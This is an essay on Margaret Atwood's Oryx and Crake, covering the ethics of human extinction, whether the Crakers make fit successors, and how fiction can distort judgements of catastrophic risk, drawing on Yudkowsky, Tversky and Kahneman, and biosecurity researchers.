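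Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is bad in itself, or because of what it prevents. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole future. Others point to art, science, or projects that would remain unfinished. People who hold these views would condemn both versions of the story, because even the voluntary one, which avoids the suffering, gives up everything that later generations might have done.

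Pro-extinctionists think a world without us would be better. Most of them forbid killing, so they would condemn Crake's method, but they might prefer the world it leaves behind and could welcome the voluntary version. Torres names one exception, the Gaia Liberation Front. It regards humans as a cancer on the biosphere and has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens, so its members would presumably have approved of Crake.

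If the Crakers count as human, humanity may not have ended. Torres notes that some philosophers use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they belong to another species. Crake made the Crakers from human embryos, so they are descendants in a fairly literal sense. If their moral status matches ours, then even a plague that killed every other human would be, in Torres's words, "more like genocide than omnicide". It would be no less wicked, but people would still exist afterwards.

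How much the Crakers' survival helps someone with a further-loss view depends on which loss they fear. Good lives would continue in great numbers, but people who hope that our descendants will settle the galaxy would lose nearly everything they hope for, because the Crakers neither build nor want machines. Pro-extinctionists would also disagree with each other. Those who object to suffering would still object, because Crakers would be born and get hurt, while the environmentalists would consider the Crakers nearly ideal successors.

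### What Crake failed to remove

These verdicts assume that the Crakers will stay as Crake designed them. The design had partly failed even before he died. Atwood said at MIT that Crake tried and failed to remove singing, dreaming and the habit of asking questions. He also thought he had eliminated the part of the brain responsible for God. Yet the Crakers want to know who made them, and Snowman's improvised answers turn into a religion in which they revere Crake and Oryx.

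Late in the first novel, while Snowman is away, the Crakers build an image of him and chant to it to bring him home. Crake had warned that symbolic thinking would begin their downfall, leading through idols and kings to slavery and war. One of the Craker men is already beginning to look like a leader, which was supposed to be impossible.

In *MaddAddam*, Toby teaches a Craker boy called Blackbeard to write, and he takes over the telling of the story, although Atwood had said in 2004 that the Crakers would never write anything. Several of the surviving women also have children by Craker men, so the two species begin to mix. Some of these children are conceived after the men mistake the scent of two women for a sign that they are ready to mate. Crake had removed sexual coercion only for a world without humans, so nothing in the men's design has prepared them for a woman who is unwilling.

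A reviewer writing for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited resources, reads the Crakers' story as a failure of alignment, the problem of making an intelligent system share its maker's values. Crake has total control over the Crakers' design, and he manages to remove their humour but not their art or religion. The reviewer takes his failure as a warning to anyone who expects to set the values of a new kind of mind.

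On the opposite reading, the failure makes the Crakers better heirs. People with further-loss views fear losing music, curiosity and storytelling, among other things, and in *MaddAddam* the Crakers have all three. Crake's own values were appalling, so it is not obviously bad that his creations don't share them. But the best argument for the Crakers was their peacefulness. If art and worship can return, the kings and wars that Crake expected to follow might return too, and the two later novels don't cover enough time to show whether they do.

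### Whose utopia it is

*'Someone Else's Utopia'* (Roddis, 2013) gives the most favourable reading of the Crakers. Roddis argues that whether the novel is dystopian, as most critics call it, depends on whose point of view one takes. Snowman is hungry, sunburnt and bitten by insects in a world where the Crakers have all they need. The ruins that horrify him are full of plants and animals. She answers the complaint that the Crakers lack human nature by asking which part of it they should have kept. Snowman lies to the Crakers constantly, and when he finds other people, he wonders whether to shoot them.

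This usefully corrects a story that readers see almost entirely through Snowman's eyes. But it is unfair to judge human nature by a starving, feverish man with good reason to fear strangers, when the people whose lives might have given a better impression are dead. Samuel's remark about value also applies, since the world that suits the Crakers so well was once of value to billions of others.

Roddis admits she is reading against the grain of the book and probably against Atwood's intentions. She treats the Crakers as a symbol of a better way of thinking about nature and technology, and says the move from Snowman to the Crakers is philosophical rather than physical. Human beings could therefore work towards her utopia without being replaced.

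## What a novel can be evidence for

Roddis can read the Crakers as a symbol without asking whether anyone could make them, but readers who take Crake as a warning need a reason to think similar events could happen. Atwood has offered a reason, though she claims less for it than readers might expect from the clippings in her cellar.

### What Atwood claims for the book

Atwood calls *Oryx and Crake* speculative fiction, by which she means stories set on Earth that use means already more or less available. In *The Handmaid's Tale and Oryx and Crake in Context* (2004), she reserves the term science fiction for books about things we can't yet do and beings we can never meet. She says she makes this distinction to avoid false advertising, since she could not deliver "the talking squid of Saturn".

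Atwood's definition of speculative fiction is looser than it sounds. In Lightspeed's *Margaret Atwood*, an interview about *MaddAddam*, the interviewer objected that nobody can know in advance what is possible, since some very clever people expect us to upload our minds to computers within a century and others just as clever think the idea ridiculous. Atwood replied that if people can argue about it, it belongs to speculative fiction. By that test, calling a novel speculative fiction implies almost nothing about how likely its events are, because people can argue about an event that has one chance in a billion.

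In the 2004 essay, Atwood also describes the book as an adventure romance, in which a hero goes on a quest, combined with a Menippean satire, a form that mocks intellectual obsession. Her example of such satire is Laputa, the floating island in *Gulliver's Travels*, and she puts the Watson-Crick Institute chapters in the same class. She adds that Laputa could never exist, while Watson-Crick is close to being real, but that this difference has little to do with the role each plays in its book.

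Atwood says that readers expect psychologically plausible people from "the novel proper", the realistic kind that Jane Austen wrote, and she places *Oryx and Crake* outside that tradition. This is a reason for caution about treating Crake as a case study, since he can be a very good portrait of an obsession without resembling anyone who would plan a real attack.

Atwood's claim to a factual basis concerns the novel's inventions. Science Friday's *Margaret Atwood On The Science Behind 'Oryx And Crake'* (2016) presents a radio interview from April 2004 in which she said that clippings for "every little factoid in the book" had filled two boxes. Each clipping could support one piece of the story, but none could show that the pieces would combine as they do in the plot. Atwood writes that she "saw" the book while watching a rare bird, a red-headed crake, from a balcony in Australia, and worked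 out the details later, so the plot did not grow out of the research either.

Atwood herself makes limited claims for the novel. She writes in the essay that an author is concerned with plausibility more than factual truth, and that readers must believe a thing while they are reading, whether or not it could happen. When the radio host asked if the book was a warning or a prediction, she said that nobody can predict the future because there are too many variables. At MIT, she compared the book to *A Christmas Carol*, since readers can close it and find that they have a second chance, as Scrooge does when he wakes up. Such a warning succeeds if the events never happen, but without support from outside the story, readers would have no reason to heed it.

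### Why stories mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, thinks that stories damage judgements of risk. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he observes that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. The journalists know the films are invented, but they recall them as something that happened once and might well happen again. He calls this generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating an invented event as evidence of what really happens.

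Part of Yudkowsky's explanation is anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. People who had seen 15 gave a median answer of 25%, and people who had seen 65 gave 45%. Paying them for accuracy made no difference. In later studies of such effects, people typically denied that the irrelevant information had influenced them. Yudkowsky asks how much more influence we should expect from a whole book if a number on a wheel can do this. The question is fair, but the experiments he describes did not test novels, and *Oryx and Crake* does not leave readers with a number as the wheel did.

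Another experiment comes closer to fiction because it used scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

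The second scenario contains the first, so it cannot be more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, and only 0.14% for the suspension alone. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, and the reason made the break easier to believe.

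Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a shady businessman to students and asked them to rank what the police might find out about him. The students ranked the murder of an employee as more likely when told it was done to stop him from talking to the police. In Atwood's novel, Crake's father was murdered, and HelthWyzer's infected vitamins give Crake a method to copy. These details make the plague easier to believe, even though each one makes that exact sequence of events less probable.

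A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Yudkowsky give a talk on the subject, called this sort of example ridiculous because plausible does not mean probable. But the analysts in Istanbul were choosing percentages, so they were estimating probability and not just judging how coherent the story was. The distinction between plausible and probable applies better to Atwood, who claims only that her story is plausible.

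Yudkowsky complains more broadly that people who discuss existential risks, which could end humanity, often take their categories and strategies from films and novels, a habit he calls "outright surrender". This can make planning worse. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" attacks and taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

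An example with invented numbers shows how Crake could have a similar effect. Suppose that of 1,000 possible pandemics caused by engineered organisms, 200 are deliberate, 20 of those are the work of one person, and in one of those 20 the virus is hidden in a commercial drug. Stricter drug testing would help in that one case, while faster detection of new diseases might help in all 1,000.

Yudkowsky also writes, in Read the Sequences' *Making History Available*, that people can make the opposite mistake and not be moved enough by real events. A reader who can picture the red patches spreading across Jimmy's monitors but has never heard of the 2001 anthrax letters has probably made both mistakes.

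### Reading fiction critically

Levontin and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's remark about surrender and respond that anyone who constructs a scenario for an engineered pandemic has to speculate, because history offers so little evidence. "There is no scientific alternative to imagination," they write. They describe an exercise in which analysts assessing the risk of attacks on crops played the part of the attacker. The analysts chose a target, picked a suitable pest or disease from a list and wrote a short scenario, including the attacker's motives and chances of success, much as a novelist planning a thriller would. Levontin and colleagues therefore want researchers to read fiction critically, with help from people trained to interpret texts, because a story may still influence researchers who merely declare it fictional.

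Yudkowsky's own evidence supports Levontin and colleagues. He advises readers not to let fiction anchor their judgement, but he also reports that telling people to avoid anchoring does little or no good. If so, deciding to ignore *Oryx and Crake* will do little or nothing to undo its effect on someone who has read it. Critical reading might work better, but Levontin and colleagues do not test this. Although finding scenarios takes imagination, novels are not necessarily a good place to look for them, because novelists leave out dull possibilities that analysts working through a list would include.

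There is better evidence for a more modest remedy, which is to count cases instead of estimating percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because everyone in it is also in the first. When students were asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. People who want to use Crake in planning could count cases in the same way, as in the example of the 1,000 pandemics.

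Levontin and colleagues worry that, because thriller writers consult scientists and read security studies, a biosecurity researcher who turns to their novels may find "their own expertise reflected back at them". Atwood's clippings raise the same problem. If her book agrees with what scientists were saying in 2003, that is partly because she had been reading about their work, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

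Levontin and colleagues also worry about surveillance. In three of the four stories they examine most closely, the heroes rely on it to catch or kill the plotter, and the security literature tends to recommend it too. They find this agreement disconcerting because it may keep people from imagining other answers, though they concede that their sample is too small for general conclusions. *Oryx and Crake* does not fit the pattern, because Crake prepares the plague inside a Compound that the CorpSeCorps guard closely.

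Their last worry is that a story might give an attacker ideas, though it could also make an attack less likely by prompting people to take precautions. They do not estimate which effect is larger. In an interview for her publisher, Penguin Random House, Atwood calls the attack in her novel "an old plot", poisoning the wells, so at least its basic idea was available to attackers long before she wrote it.

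### Foresight and its costs

On a Stanford law blog, Sherkow credits the novel with foresight. Technology companies have since built vast campuses for their staff, and teenagers watch online videos for hours as Jimmy and Crake did. Meat grown without an animal is on its way, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR has made mixing species less preposterous. The only wrong prediction he mentions is that people in the novel still use DVDs. When the book came out, Sherkow thought a world without government was pure fantasy. A decade or so later, he still doubted that society would ever look like Atwood's, but thought it had moved closer.

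The list is impressive, but Sherkow drew it up afterwards, when he knew which inventions to look for. Yudkowsky describes a study in which students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those told a particular outcome, true or not, thought it had been much more predictable than the other students did. A fair test of Atwood's foresight would list all the book's inventions, including the forgotten ones, and compare her record with other novelists'. Even a good result would be little evidence about the plague, because a writer who is right about online video can still be wrong about what a bioengineer could do with a virus.

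The law professor Hank Greely answered Sherkow on the same page. He is tired of people using dystopias as realistic warnings, because "what almost always comes is muddling through". Stories about muddling through are seldom memorable. George Orwell wrote one, *Keep the Aspidistra Flying*, but it is far less well remembered than *1984*. Greely fears that memorable dystopias make people reject useful inventions such as Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. He imagines someone admitting that it sounds good, "but pretty soon we'll have Crakers!"

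Greely does not name anyone who has refused Golden Rice because of a novel, but an experiment Yudkowsky describes makes the worry reasonable. When researchers gave people information that raised their estimate of a technology's risks, the same people also lowered their estimate of its benefits, although the information had nothing to do with benefits. A frightening story about gene editing could have the same effect. Atwood did not intend this. In the publisher's interview she asks readers not to think the book anti-science, and she told Lightspeed that choosing a baby's features from a catalogue is probably a bad idea but using genetic engineering to eliminate disease is probably a very good one. Readers can still miss the distinction between these uses.

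Greely's remark about muddling through is weaker. Humanity has muddled through so far, but it would have the same record whether the chance of a catastrophe next century were tiny or quite large. According to research Yudkowsky cites, people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. When dams and levees stop the regular small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage rises.

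### Fact, extrapolation and invention

Some of the things that seem strangest in the novel are borrowed from fact, such as the goat that produces spider silk in its milk. Atwood told Science Friday that such goats had been "up and running in Montreal for some years", and that the silk was good for bulletproof vests. The press clipping was already evidence that the goats existed, so the novel adds none, but it may be where many readers first hear of them.

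Other parts of the novel extend existing research. Companies raise pigs to grow organs for human patients, for example. Atwood said in the same interview that researchers were trying to do this and had not yet solved the problem of rejection. Surgeons have since transplanted gene-edited pig hearts and kidneys into living patients, so she was right about the direction. Other people can check an extrapolation like this because it starts from a known state of the art and they can judge how far the next step is.

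The plague has no such starting point. Atwood decides that Crake's virus behaves as he planned. She told her publisher that she almost abandoned the book during the anthrax scare of 2001 because real life was coming too close to her inventions. She added that the scare stayed small only because of the limits of the agent used, and in the novel she removes those limits. If Montague is right that nobody can calculate from a design how a new organism will behave in the world, even Crake could not have known that his virus would work.

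Invention of this kind does less harm to the argument about successors, because people who ask whether the Crakers should inherit the Earth are asking what would be right if the Crakers were healthy and peaceful. But Atwood also invented the Crakers' religion, which Crake did not plan, so it cannot show that real designers would lose control of what they make.
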